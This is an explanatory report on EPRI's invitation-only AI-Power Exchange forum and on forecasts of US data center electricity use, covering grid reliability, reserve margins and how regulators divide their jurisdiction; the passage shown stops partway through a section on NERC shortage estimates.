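# EPRI's AI-Power Exchange (APEX) and the electricity demand of AI

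## What did EPRI launch, and what is it meant to do?

On November 3, 2026, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) launched the AI-Power Exchange (APEX), an invitation-only forum where senior leaders discuss AI's growing demand for electricity and its effect on the reliability and price of power. EPRI is a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry and gets most of its funding from its members. It says it reaches more than 450 companies in 45 countries.

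AI models run in data centers, large buildings full of computers, and the biggest new ones need as much electricity as a city. Power companies struggle to build fast enough to supply them. A new transmission line can take up to ten years, according to Energy Central's *Unlocking AI Potential with Data Center Flexibility*. In *EPRI’s Headroom Framework*, EPRI vice president Manjuré (2026) listed other problems for grid planners: developers file duplicate requests for power, there is little history to forecast from, the new demand is spread unevenly across regions, and some of it can disturb the grid.

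EPRI's web page for the forum, *APEX*, is mostly about the forum's purpose and has very little on how it works in practice. It gives no launch date, venue, list of speakers, budget, meeting calendar or criteria for an invitation. EPRI invites visitors to browse member profiles, but the text of the page identifies members only by type of institution.

### The case for a forum

EPRI's APEX covers two subjects, the electricity that AI consumes and the spread of AI through industry, including power companies. *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* (Scott, 2026) calls these "power for AI" and "AI for power", a useful way to sort EPRI's recent work. Most of the public argument is about power for AI.

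EPRI argues that regulators, policymakers and research institutions everywhere are struggling with data center growth, and that those who work alone lose time and repeat mistakes others have already made. Countries and companies also write their rules for AI "often in isolation", and in EPRI's view some of those rules stifle innovation. EPRI wants to bring these groups together to share research faster among people senior enough to act on it. Each organization would then make its own decisions with better evidence and less duplicated effort.

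EPRI was itself founded in response to a similar complaint. In November 1965 a blackout across the northeastern United States left 30 million people without electricity. By EPRI's account, leaders in Congress were troubled that the nation depended on a fragmented industry with no unified planning or research. Chauncey Starr, who became EPRI's founder, presented the Senate Commerce Committee with a plan for an independent research organization. That plan led to a body with laboratories, staff and a research budget. APEX is much more limited. EPRI describes no research program for it, so any results have to come from what its members do after they talk.

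It is hard to judge how much duplication there is. EPRI gives no example of one regulator repeating another's mistake, but such cases are plausible because dozens of US states are now writing rates and contract terms for data centers at the same time. However, many of the people concerned were already meeting. In May 2026, Ratnayake, an EPRI executive, presented EPRI's data center work at the annual meeting of the National Council on Electricity Policy (NCEP), where US state officials share their experience (*Powering Data Centers in a High Growth Era*, Ratnayake 2026). She closed by asking the audience what EPRI had left out and whether they were willing to share data.

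EPRI also held closed meetings of its own during Climate Week in New York in September 2026. It hosted an invitation-only roundtable with the consultancy EY on how utilities can serve new demand from AI, electrification and industry while keeping power affordable (EPRI, 2026). It held another with Nareit, a trade association for real estate companies, and promised "candid and confidential" discussion. Each meeting lasted one morning, and outsiders could write in to ask for a place. APEX differs in having members, who come from around the world. Having members suggests that the same group will meet repeatedly.

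### Who gets an invitation

EPRI gives two slightly different descriptions of the membership. The first lists regulators, national laboratories, government, finance, non-governmental organizations, philanthropies and "other public benefit organizations". The second leaves out finance and non-governmental organizations and adds universities. EPRI says the members' expertise ranges from energy systems and grid operations to climate finance and the governance of technology.

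Neither description mentions the utilities that deliver power or the technology companies that use it, a striking gap for a forum on AI and electricity. A year earlier, EPRI had gathered a very different group. EPRI Journal (2025) described a panel of chief executives who discussed how EPRI could help meet demand from AI, followed by a talk from the head of Commonwealth Edison, Chicago's electric utility, on his company's planning and investment.

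The companies do take part in EPRI's AI work, through two technical programs that EPRI presents alongside APEX. DCFlex runs research and field trials on data centers that can vary their power use. Energy Central reported in 2025 that it had grown from 14 members to 45 in about a year. The Open Power AI Consortium (OPAI) builds and tests AI tools for the power industry. Utility Dive named the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Articul8 as its founding partners. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium* lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as members, along with utilities and grid operators. By May 2026 the consortium had more than 250 members, according to Scott.

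So EPRI seems to have divided the work: companies that build, supply and power data centers develop technical tools together through DCFlex, while people who oversee, finance or study them talk separately through APEX. The division is loose, though. When EPRI (2026) announced Flex MOSAIC, a voluntary scheme for classifying large customers by how they can cut demand, it counted regulators among the more than 65 organizations that had worked on it through DCFlex. The published description of APEX also doesn't exclude utility executives. EPRI has published a list of the kinds of people it wants at the forum, which is weaker evidence about it than an attendance list would be.

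### What the members can read

The resource library is the most concrete part of APEX so far. It holds eight newsletters and thirteen papers, and EPRI files every paper under either DCFlex or OPAI. It contains no minutes, joint statements or recommendations from APEX itself.

The eight DCFlex papers deal mostly with power for AI. *Powering Intelligence 2026* contains EPRI's updated scenarios of how much electricity US data centers will use. *Win-Win* examines whether new demand from data centers and other sources could lower average retail prices, contrary to the common fear that it will raise bills. Two documents explain Flex MOSAIC, and another covers how developers can work with the communities around their sites. *An Industry Playbook for Unlocking System Potential with Flexibility* gives a proposed method for estimating headroom, the amount of new demand a grid can take before it needs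 more generation, storage or transmission.

The five OPAI papers are more varied. One tests how accurately large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answer questions about the power sector. Another considers whether quantum computers could replace the graphics chips that AI now runs on, and a third examines how ready utilities are to use AI.

A regulator could learn a lot from this collection, but the work comes from EPRI's own programs, and EPRI's scenarios are one set among several that forecasters have published. Making evidence-based decisions would seem to require members to compare competing estimates, and for that someone will have to provide the other scenarios.

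### What APEX does not do

Despite its name, nobody trades anything on APEX. In the electricity business, a power exchange is usually a market where companies buy and sell power for particular hours of the day. APEX is also separate from the Data Center POWER eXchange, a conference run by the trade magazine POWER. Patel (2026) reported on the conference's 2026 meeting in *Beyond the Demand Forecast*. The meeting covered some of the same questions as APEX, including access to the grid and who should pay for it.

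EPRI claims no authority for APEX to set rates, approve projects or write reliability standards, and it offers no money for power plants, lines or data centers. Regulators and governments that join keep their existing powers. The strongest claim on EPRI's page is that APEX "directly informs" the intersection of AI uses, the limits of the power system and "regulatory alignment", which EPRI does not define. Alignment could mean only that regulators use the same vocabulary, or it could mean that several countries adopt similar conditions for connecting data centers. Getting countries to adopt similar conditions would be a real achievement for a discussion group, and members would have to do it through their own procedures.

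### Power, energy and the peak

Most disagreements about AI and electricity depend on a few basic quantities, which news reports often confuse. Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is the total electricity the customer uses over a period, so its units, such as the megawatt-hour, combine power with time.

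A data center that draws a steady 100 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh). That is roughly as much as 80,000 average American homes, which each use between 10 and 11 megawatt-hours a year. A national total is hundreds of times larger, and forecasters state it in terawatt-hours (TWh), each of which is 1,000 GWh.

Real data centers rarely draw their maximum all year. If the same building averages 70 MW, it uses about 613 GWh a year, but the grid must still be able to supply 100 MW whenever the computers draw that much. Estimates of data center demand can therefore look very different. One analyst may add up the connections developers have requested, in gigawatts, while another estimates the energy the buildings will use. Multiplying the first figure by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a ceiling on the second, often a very high one.

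The grid as a whole has a similar gap between maximum and average demand. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and batteries and other storage can so far cover only part of the gap. Planners therefore size the system for the peak, the highest demand they expect at any one time, which typically comes on a very hot summer afternoon or a very cold winter morning. They add a margin for broken equipment and bad forecasts. The industry says a region has resource adequacy if it has enough generation, storage and flexible demand to meet the peak with that margin.

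Suppose a region has a peak demand of 10 GW and an average demand of 6 GW. In an average hour, two fifths of the capacity it needs at the peak is surplus. If the 100 MW data center is added, existing plants can easily serve it in most hours, and the region's yearly energy use rises by less than 2%. At the peak, however, they may have no spare capacity. If planners keep a 15% margin, the region needs about 115 MW of additional capacity, which it will use fully for only a few hours a year.

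When he endorsed DCFlex, Joe Dominguez, who heads the power producer Constellation, told EPRI that the system can handle the most extreme days and is "often underutilized" on the others. He said the hard part is managing the peak hours, and that there is no general lack of energy for data centers. This view is convenient for Constellation, which owns a large fleet of existing power plants and profits when they sell more, but the arithmetic supports it. If the example data center shut down for the 88 hours in which the region is shortest of power, it would give up 1% of its energy and add nothing to demand in those hours.

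In *The Fastest New Capacity Is the Grid You Already Have*, Larson (2026) extended the argument from power plants to the grid: rules on how fully companies use existing lines, flexible connections and newer transmission technology could free idle capacity sooner than anyone could build new lines. But regional averages hide local limits. A data center draws its power at one place, through particular lines and a particular substation, and these can be full even when the region has plenty of spare capacity.

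### Training a model and running it

Data centers do two main kinds of AI work. The first is training, in which developers use thousands of chips to process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust a model's internal numbers step by step, often for weeks or months. The chips must exchange results constantly, so developers have usually kept them close together, which requires a great deal of power in one location. In August 2025, EPRI (2025) and the research group Epoch AI forecast that training a single leading model could take more than 4 GW by 2030, or as much power as forty of the data centers in the example. The power needed for such a training run had been more than doubling every year, even as chips and methods became more efficient.

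Answering each user's request takes a little computing, called inference. Different requests can go to different machines, so inference is much easier to spread across locations than training. Latitude Media's *EPRI, NVIDIA, Prologis and InfraPartners Announce Collaboration* describes a plan to take advantage of this by building data centers of only 5 to 20 MW at or near substations with spare capacity. The partners aimed to have at least five pilot sites in development across the United States by the end of 2026.

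EPRI introduces one paper in the library by stating that AI, particularly the training of large models, is driving the growth in electricity demand, and another by stating that AI has entered a phase of growth "driven primarily by inference". Both can be true, because training sets the size of the largest single sites, while inference accumulates with every new user and every longer task. The difference matters to grid planners because a multi-gigawatt training site may need its own power plants and new high-voltage lines, whereas a small inference site may fit within a substation's spare capacity, provided enough of the work can run there.

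The difference between training and inference also affects what a data center can do when electricity demand peaks. A developer can save the state of a training run and resume it later, though this delays the work, while a person waiting for an answer will notice an interruption at once. But an operator with sites in several regions can send inference requests to whichever one has power.

### Utilities, grid operators and regulators

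The developer of the 100 MW data center would normally start with the local utility, which owns the wires and bills customers. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the new load and, if not, what it must build. Studying, approving and building the connection is called interconnection. In some states the utility also owns the power plants that serve its customers, while in others it buys power for them on a wholesale market.

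The grid operator balances supply and demand from second to second across a whole region, and checks years ahead that the region will have enough capacity for the peak. One such operator, PJM, runs the largest US wholesale electricity market, and its territory includes the cluster of data centers in Virginia. PJM owns no power plants or power lines. In parts of the country without an independent operator, including most of the Southeast, utilities do the balancing themselves.

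Regulators decide what these companies may do and what they may charge. A state commission approves the rates that a utility's retail customers pay, including any special terms for very large customers, and in many states it also decides whether the utility may build a new plant. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards and assesses risks to the grid. One data center can therefore concern the state commission because of its rates, FERC because of its effect on wholesale prices, and NERC if its behavior threatens grid stability.

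The boundaries between them are unsettled. A very large data center may connect directly to the high-voltage transmission network, where FERC's authority is strongest, but its owner is still a retail customer, and states have traditionally had jurisdiction over retail customers. In November 2025, EPRI's *Regulatory, Policy, and Technology Trends Digest* (2025) led with the dispute over how far FERC's jurisdiction over these connections extends.

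APEX's international membership adds a further complication because other countries divide regulatory duties differently. In Britain, one national regulator oversees both the networks and the retail market. Such a regulator could adopt a connection policy on its own, while in the United States the same policy might require FERC and a state commission to agree on who has the right to decide.

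## How much electricity will AI data centers use by 2030?

US data centers used between 177 and 192 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 4 to 5% of the national total. Recent forecasts for 2030 range from 380 to 843 TWh. Even at the lowest forecast, use would roughly double in six years, and the lowest and highest forecasts differ by more than twice the amount used in 2024. These figures include work other than AI, such as storing files, streaming video and running ordinary business software.

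The forecast in APEX's library is EPRI's own. In February, *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) projected that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030.

### From a list of projects to a percentage

EPRI's researchers start by gathering the capacity of data centers in each state that are operating, under construction or announced. They sort the announced ones into advanced and early planning, then assume that developers will finish a certain share of each group by 2030. The shares below come from EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026).

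| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

A state with 1 GW in each of the three groups would gain a little under 1.25 GW of new capacity in the Low scenario, 1.85 GW in the Medium and 2.3 GW in the High. Most of the difference comes from projects in advanced planning, so the assumption about those projects deserves the most scrutiny. It is a judgment, because nobody has a long record of how often developers finish AI campuses of this size. Hardly any existed until recently.

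The researchers then convert capacity into energy. A new data center fills up over several years, and its actual peak usually stays well below the maximum its owner announced, so EPRI warns against treating announced megawatts as a forecast of near-term demand. Data centers use 380 TWh in its Low scenario and 790 TWh in its High scenario. Total US electricity demand grows by 2% to 3.6% a year in these scenarios, compared with 0.8% a year from 2019 to 2024.

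EPRI's projections stop at 2030 because later demand depends on projects that nobody has announced yet. Today's announcements are a reasonable guide to 2030, since projects take years to build and hardware makers plan three to five years ahead.

### Why the range went up

EPRI says the new range is about 60% higher than its 2024 estimates. It attributes the increase to projects, especially large AI sites, that developers announced or started in the 18 months before the study.

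EPRI published two sets of estimates in 2024, and it is not clear which one the 60% is measured against. In May, EPRI projected that data centers would use 4.6% to 9.1% of US electricity by 2030. The top of that range was about 403 TWh, according to Energy Central, and the new High scenario, published 21 months later, is nearly double that. The 60% probably refers to EPRI's *Powering Data Centers* (2024), which came out in October and had three scenarios, as the new study does. If so, the October range topped out near 490 TWh.

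That large revision is based mostly on announcements and construction sites, and very little on electricity already used.

### The most exposed states, and AI's share

In Virginia, data centers already use more than a quarter of the state's electricity. EPRI's FAQs put the share at 41% to 59% by 2030, while *Powering Intelligence*, a short brief on the same study, gives 39% to 57%. EPRI doesn't explain the discrepancy, but in either range, data centers could use about half of the state's electricity. Seven more states pass 20% in the Medium scenario: Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming.

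Energy Central also lists Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico, Ohio and Pennsylvania as states where the share could exceed 10%. Texas is one of the largest markets in absolute terms, with demand similar to Virginia's if cryptocurrency mining is included. Developers are moving into new states to find power, land and quick permits, and in most cases tax breaks also influence their choice.

EPRI estimates that AI accounts for only 15% to 25% of data center electricity today. That is 27 to 48 TWh, or around 1% of US electricity. AI's share is rising fast, but EPRI's FAQs give no figure for 2030.

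*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by EPRI and Epoch AI, put the capacity of US AI data centers at 5 GW in 2025 and projected more than 50 GW by 2030. If those data centers average 70% of capacity, a rate the study uses elsewhere, they will use about 300 TWh a year, perhaps half of all data center use in a mid-range forecast. This estimate is very uncertain because the study's separate methods for projecting AI capacity gave results from 30 to 70 GW, or roughly 180 to 430 TWh a year.

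### Average demand or capacity?

Scott's slides give EPRI's 2030 forecast in gigawatts, with 45 GW in the Low scenario and 94 GW in the High scenario, but don't specify whether these are averages or maximums.

Scott's figures of 45 and 94 GW are average demand, give or take 4%. EPRI's published energy figures, 380 and 790 TWh, work out to an average of 43 and 90 GW over the 8,760 hours of the year. The 4% difference is close to what power lines typically lose between the plant and the customer, which may explain it.

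Capacity is much higher. Blanford and colleagues estimate that "nominal IT capacity", the power a building can deliver to its computers, excluding cooling, will reach 56 to 132 GW in 2030, up from 35 to 44 GW in 2024. Comparing EPRI's 94 GW with another group's capacity forecast would make EPRI look far more cautious than it is.

In 2024, average demand was roughly 21 GW, or between 48% and 60% of nominal IT capacity. In 2030, it would be 77% of capacity in the Low scenario and 68% in the High. EPRI's forecast therefore seems to assume that operators will use their data centers more heavily as well as build more of them. That may well happen, because AI training keeps chips busy around the clock. But if utilization stayed at its 2024 level, the High scenario would come to between 550 and 700 TWh instead of 790 TWh.

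### Counting chips instead of buildings

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, instead starts with market research on how many servers and AI chips manufacturers will ship. The researchers assumed that an AI server stays in use for five years to work out how many would be running at any time, then multiplied that number by the average power each one draws. Finally, they added storage and networking equipment and scaled the total up for cooling and other building loads.

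Their central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh. They then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change | Result in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh |
| AI servers last four years | 590 TWh |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh |
| Inference servers work harder and draw more power when idle | 782 TWh |
| Every assumption at its lowest or highest | 521 or 843 TWh |

The assumptions about inference servers have the largest single effect on the estimate. Smith and colleagues assume that these servers run at 20% of their computing capability in 2030, compared with 80% for servers that train models. Raising the 20% to 30%, and also raising the assumed power draw of idle machines, adds 133 TWh with the same number of chips. Electricity use therefore depends heavily on how intensively people use AI, even once the hardware is in place.

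The Berkeley estimate is higher than EPRI's Medium scenario in terawatt-hours but lower as a share of US electricity (11.8% against 13%), because they use different national totals. EPRI's percentages imply that the US will use about 4,200 to 4,700 TWh in 2030, which puts the Medium scenario at about 575 TWh. Smith and colleagues took their national total from NERC, whose forecast implies about 5,500 TWh. Their estimate of 649 TWh for data centers would be at least 14% of EPRI's total. It also excludes cryptocurrency mining, which EPRI includes, so the real gap is wider.

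NERC's total looks high because it requires national demand to grow by about 5% a year from 2024, faster than in any of EPRI's scenarios. Terawatt-hours are safer than percentages for comparing forecasts.

The Berkeley team calculates that its estimated average demand of 74 GW would require 148 GW of grid connection capacity, because data centers use only about half of what they reserve.

### Why the EIA gets there twenty years later

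The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) appears to disagree with both. Its *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects consumption of 446 to 818 TWh in 2050. The top of that range is close to EPRI's High scenario for 2030.

Part of the gap exists because the EIA figure covers only servers, and the agency counts cooling and other supporting equipment elsewhere. The EIA also starts from a lower base. It estimates that servers used 7% of the electricity in commercial buildings in 2025, or a little over 100 TWh, while Smith and colleagues estimated that all data centers used 192 TWh in 2024.

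Most of the gap, however, comes from different assumptions about how fast AI hardware will spread. EIA's baseline case assumes 60 million servers in 2050, 30% of them for AI, or 18 million. Smith and colleagues expect nearly 19 million AI servers by 2030. EIA's higher case has 113 million servers in 2050, at least 60% of them for AI. Even in that case, EIA extends past trends over decades, whereas EPRI counts specific projects due within a few years. EIA's baseline also assumes that each server's power use falls by 10% every three years from 2040.

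The EIA's 2050 numbers are also hard to rely on because they are inconsistent. The agency's description of its cases lists server consumption of 800 and 1,440 TWh in 2050, far above the 446 and 818 TWh it published as results, and it doesn't explain the difference. In the foreword to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the agency's administrator describes the outlook as a study of alternative futures, "not a set of predictions". The outlook is a poor guide to 2030 and doesn't show that EPRI is wrong.

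The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, forecast about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030. That is a third below the Berkeley estimate, though the methods are similar. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about how many servers and chips companies will buy. Expectations have risen a lot since the IEA made its forecast in early 2025.

| Forecast | What it covers | Energy in a year | Average demand |
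|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, Low to High | US data centers and cryptocurrency mining, 2030 | 380–790 TWh | 43–90 GW |
| Smith and colleagues, central estimate | US data centers, 2030 | 649 TWh | 74 GW |
| Smith and colleagues, full range | US data centers, 2030 | 521–843 TWh | 59–96 GW |
| IEA (2025) | US data centers, 2030 | About 430 TWh | 49 GW |
| EIA | US servers only, 2050 | 446–818 TWh | 51–93 GW |

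In 2025, the IEA forecast that global data center electricity consumption would double by 2030, growing at around 15% a year. That would raise it from about 415 TWh in 2024 to between 830 and 960 TWh. The United States accounted for 45% of the world total. These global figures are also dated, since the website Inzonex lists a newer IEA outlook from April 2026.

### The power needed to train one model

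For a local utility, the size of the next data center matters more than national totals, and the largest data centers are for training AI models. EPRI and Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that the released models that took the most power to train were Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. Both were trained in a Memphis data center with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. Training OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 took 22 MW.

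To project the next five years, the researchers split the growth in power into three parts. Developers use more computing for each new model, which raises the power they need. Better chips do more computing per watt, which lowers it. Longer training runs spread the same work over more days, which also lowers it. So:

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

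In recent years, computing has grown by a factor of roughly 4 a year, efficiency by 1.4 and duration by 1.26. Dividing 4 by 1.4 and then by 1.26 gives a growth factor for power of 2.27 a year, close to the observed 2.1 or 2.2.

The researchers assumed that the computing used for training would keep growing 4.2-fold a year, while efficiency improved by 33% to 52% a year and the length of training runs grew by only 10% to 20% a year. Runs already last about 100 days, and one that took more than 14 or 15 months would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. Using many random combinations of these rates, the researchers forecast that the power needed for a training run would grow 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year, from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

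The lower end is much more plausible. The study does not model limits on power supply, and the researchers doubt whether a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030. The three rates also affect one another, since a company with more efficient chips may train a bigger model. Company plans already reach the lower end. OpenAI had planned 1.2 GW in Texas for 2026, and Meta 2 GW in Louisiana by 2030 with room to reach 5 GW. *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) lists xAI's Colossus II, a gigawatt-scale complex in Tennessee, among the projects announced since 2024.

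A 4 GW training run could draw its power at several locations. Google has trained models across several metropolitan areas and has reportedly linked data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. The 4 GW can't be added to EPRI's 45 or 94 GW, because it is peak power and the national scenarios already include training.

### Duplicate requests, delays and missing chips

A developer who wants one 500 MW data center may ask three utilities for power and build wherever the answer comes first. If all three utilities include the request in their forecasts, together they will count 1,500 MW of demand instead of 500 MW. These duplicate requests make utilities' forecasts hard to trust. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy Grid Strategies, found that utilities' five-year forecast of growth in peak demand had risen from 24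 GW to 166 GW in three years.

The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), a nonprofit that promotes energy efficiency, considers such forecasts opaque and thinks they may be much too high. It cites a Grid Strategies finding that the data center portion is probably about 25 GW too high. One likely cause is that some projects are counted more than once. Another is that utilities may expect new sites to fill up faster than they do.

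EPRI's method partly protects against counting the same data center more than once. Projects under construction include almost no duplicates, because developers don't build the same data center in several places. Early plans do include duplicates, but EPRI discounts them heavily. Three early requests for the same 500 MW data center would add 150 MW in the Medium scenario and 450 MW in the High scenario, both less than the 500 MW it would need. The method is weakest for projects in advanced planning in the High scenario. EPRI counts these in full, so any remaining duplicates inflate the result.

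The Berkeley estimate avoids the problem because a chip can be in only one building. Its rough agreement with EPRI's estimate is therefore more meaningful than agreement between two forecasts that both counted projects. The two estimates aren't fully independent, though, because companies would cancel both buildings and chip orders if investors lost faith in AI.

Delays are more certain than cancellations. Marshall reported that, according to the research firm Sightline Climate, about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 might open late or never because of shortages of power and grid equipment. A late project still counts toward 2030 if it opens by then, but widespread delays would lower the total. In the Berkeley central estimate, consumption rises from 464 TWh in 2028 to 649 TWh in 2030. If the whole industry were delayed by one year, the 2030 figure would be about 550 TWh.

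The supply of chips is also uncertain. Smith and colleagues expect annual shipments of AI chips to grow from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, but such forecasts become much less certain beyond the six months to two years that existing orders cover. Market analysts have already cut some estimates of 2030 shipments by as much as half. But they raised their revenue forecasts over the second half of 2025, because manufacturers are selling fewer, larger and more powerful chips. Halving the number of chips therefore doesn't halve the electricity they use. The Berkeley team also assumes that every custom AI chip goes to the United States, although Google runs some of its own in Taiwan and the Netherlands. The team does not model what happens if the grid can't power the chips that companies buy.

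EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), released on November 10, forecasts that US generation for all customers will rise by 114 TWh in 2026 and 56 TWh in 2027. To reach EPRI's High scenario, data centers alone would have to add an average of about 100 TWh a year between 2024 and 2030. The Berkeley central estimate requires 76 TWh a year, and EPRI's Low scenario requires 33 TWh. The 2027 total hides some of the growth in business demand, because the EIA expects a milder summer to reduce household use. Even so, the High scenario would require an unusually large increase in demand after 2027.

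The EIA's changing forecasts for 2026 show the risk of reading too much into one year. Utility Dive reported that late in 2025 the agency cut its forecast of 2026 generation from 4,382 to 4,327 TWh after seeing how much large load had come online, particularly in Texas. The agency now expects almost 4,390 TWh, more than before the cut, partly because the summer was hot.

These checks mostly make the top of the range less likely. The High scenario requires developers to finish everything under construction or in advanced planning within about four years, and then run the data centers at a higher share of their capacity than they do now. Demand would fall below the Low scenario only if many sites already under construction stalled or stood half empty. A result between 400 and 650 TWh seems more likely than one near 800, although forecasters have mostly had to raise their numbers in the past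 two years.

### Why cheaper AI may not use less electricity

AI is rapidly becoming more efficient, which is the most common objection to all these forecasts. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If AI needs so much less computing for the same work, it seems odd to forecast that its electricity use will double or quadruple.

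But total electricity use also depends on how many tasks people run. If the electricity for each task also fell to a thirteenth, consumption would still rise if people ran more than 13 times as many tasks. That assumption is generous, since prices can fall for reasons unrelated to energy. At a thirteenth of the price, people may use AI for jobs that weren't worth the money before, such as generating video or running agents that work unsupervised for hours. Economists call this increase in use the rebound effect.

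So far, more efficient training has not reduced AI's demand for electricity. According to EPRI and Epoch AI, better methods have cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year over the past decade, and chips have become 26% to 40% more efficient annually. Developers used the savings to train more capable models, and the power needed for the largest training runs kept rising. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched comparable American models with about a tenth of the computing. Even so, the largest American companies all announced substantial increases in AI investment for 2025.

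Spending on hardware is therefore a better guide to electricity use than cost per task. EPRI and Epoch AI note that AI chips' performance per watt and performance per dollar improve at similar rates, so a dollar's worth of new hardware draws roughly as much power as a dollar's worth of older hardware. They estimated that the $371 billion the largest companies planned to invest in AI data centers in 2025 could pay for around 10 GW of capacity. If that spending kept growing by 40% a year, US AI capacity would reach about 50 GW in 2030. If it grew by only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence had forecast, capacity would reach 30 GW.

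Efficiency could still lower electricity demand if AI became so cheap that companies couldn't earn enough from it to justify buying more chips. A technical breakthrough would take time to affect demand, because companies order equipment years ahead. EPRI's Thomas Wilson told Marshall that manufacturers would have to scale up a much more efficient server "really rapidly" for it to make much difference to power demand through 2028.

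## How can data center growth make the power supply less reliable?

Data centers can make the power supply less reliable in two ways. They can add demand faster than anyone builds the power plants and lines to serve it, so a region runs short of power on its hottest or coldest days. They can also disconnect from the grid together, without warning, when a nearby line fails. Shortages get more attention, but the clearest evidence so far that data centers disturb the grid comes from sudden disconnections.

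### How a reserve margin shrinks

Planners measure a region's cushion by its reserve margin, which compares spare capacity with peak demand:

reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

The region in the earlier example had a peak demand of 10 GW and a target margin of 15%, so it needs 11.5 GW of capacity. Suppose it has exactly that much when developers start opening data centers that each draw 100 MW at the peak.

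| Change | Peak demand | Capacity | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10.0 GW | 11.5 GW | 15% |
| Five data centers open | 10.5 GW | 11.5 GW | 9.5% |
| Five more open | 11.0 GW | 11.5 GW | 4.5% |
| A 300 MW coal plant closes | 11.0 GW | 11.2 GW | 1.8% |
| An 800 MW gas plant opens | 11.0 GW | 12.0 GW | 9.1% |

The ten data centers raise peak demand by only 10%, but they use up two-thirds of the spare capacity. The failure of one large power plant on a peak day could then leave the region short of power. Even with the new gas plant, the region is still 650 MW below its target.

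New load tends to arrive before the infrastructure to serve it, because a developer can often finish a data center in two or three years, while a new transmission line can take up to ten. NERC's chief executive told Congress in March that projected growth in power plants and transmission lags behind what data centers and other large loads need (Robb, 2026). NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* attributes the lag to supply chains, slow approvals and the interconnection process.

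The usual target is that a region should run short of power on no more than one day in ten years. Planners simulate many combinations of weather and equipment failures to find the margin of spare capacity that meets this target. They also decide how much to count on each plant at the peak, since solar panels produce nothing on a dark winter morning. Before last winter, some markets changed how they count these contributions, which cut the expected contribution of wind by 14 GW, Utility Dive reported.

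### NERC's forecasts, region by region

NERC publishes a long-term assessment every year and a shorter one before each summer and winter.

| Assessment | Areas at risk | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term, for 2026–2030 | The central US, PJM, Texas and parts of the Pacific Northwest | Demand growing faster than supply |
| Summer 2026 | New England, the Pacific Northwest and western Texas | Extreme heat, drought, or low wind and solar output |
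| Winter 2026–27 | Parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England | Limits on gas pipelines and transmission in extreme weather |

In its long-term assessment, released in January 2026, NERC forecast that summer peak demand would rise by 224 GW, or 24%, over ten years, mostly because of new data centers. Winter peak demand would rise by 246 GW. The forecast summer increase was 69% larger than the one NERC had published a year earlier, according to Utility Dive. PJM's reserve margin is projected to fall short of its target from 2029.

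NERC rated 13 of 23 areas in North America at elevated or high risk of power shortages over the next five years. A NERC official told POWER Magazine that a high-risk area either misses its reserve target or exceeds the limit on expected shortages, roughly one day in ten years, at some point in that period. In an elevated-risk area, shortages are likely mainly in more extreme weather.

The seasonal outlooks show less risk. NERC found no high-risk areas for summer 2026, according to Larson (2026) in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*. Three areas that had been at elevated risk in summer 2025 returned to normal: ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, and the grid operators MISO and SPP, which cover much of the central United States. *Solar Energy and Storage Reduces Risk of Outages* credits new solar panels and batteries. It also helped that data centers were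 using less power than expected, as Marshall (2026) reported in *Data center slowdown eases risks to summer grid*.

MISO and ERCOT can be at normal risk this summer but at high risk in the long-term assessment because the long-term map rates each area by its worst year through 2030, as Moura and Hegerle (2026) explained to FERC in *Long-Term Reliability Assessment*.

NERC expects demand to rise in 21 of the 23 areas this coming winter but says the supply outlook has improved (Skinner, 2026, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). The remaining danger is mostly in delivering fuel and power. Pipeline and transmission limits could cause shortages in extreme weather (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

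### How much of the shortage comes from data centers?

NERC forecasts 224 GW of new demand, most of it from data centers, and 105 GW of power plant retirements. Serving that demand and replacing the retired plants would take 329 GW of capacity, before any reserve margin.

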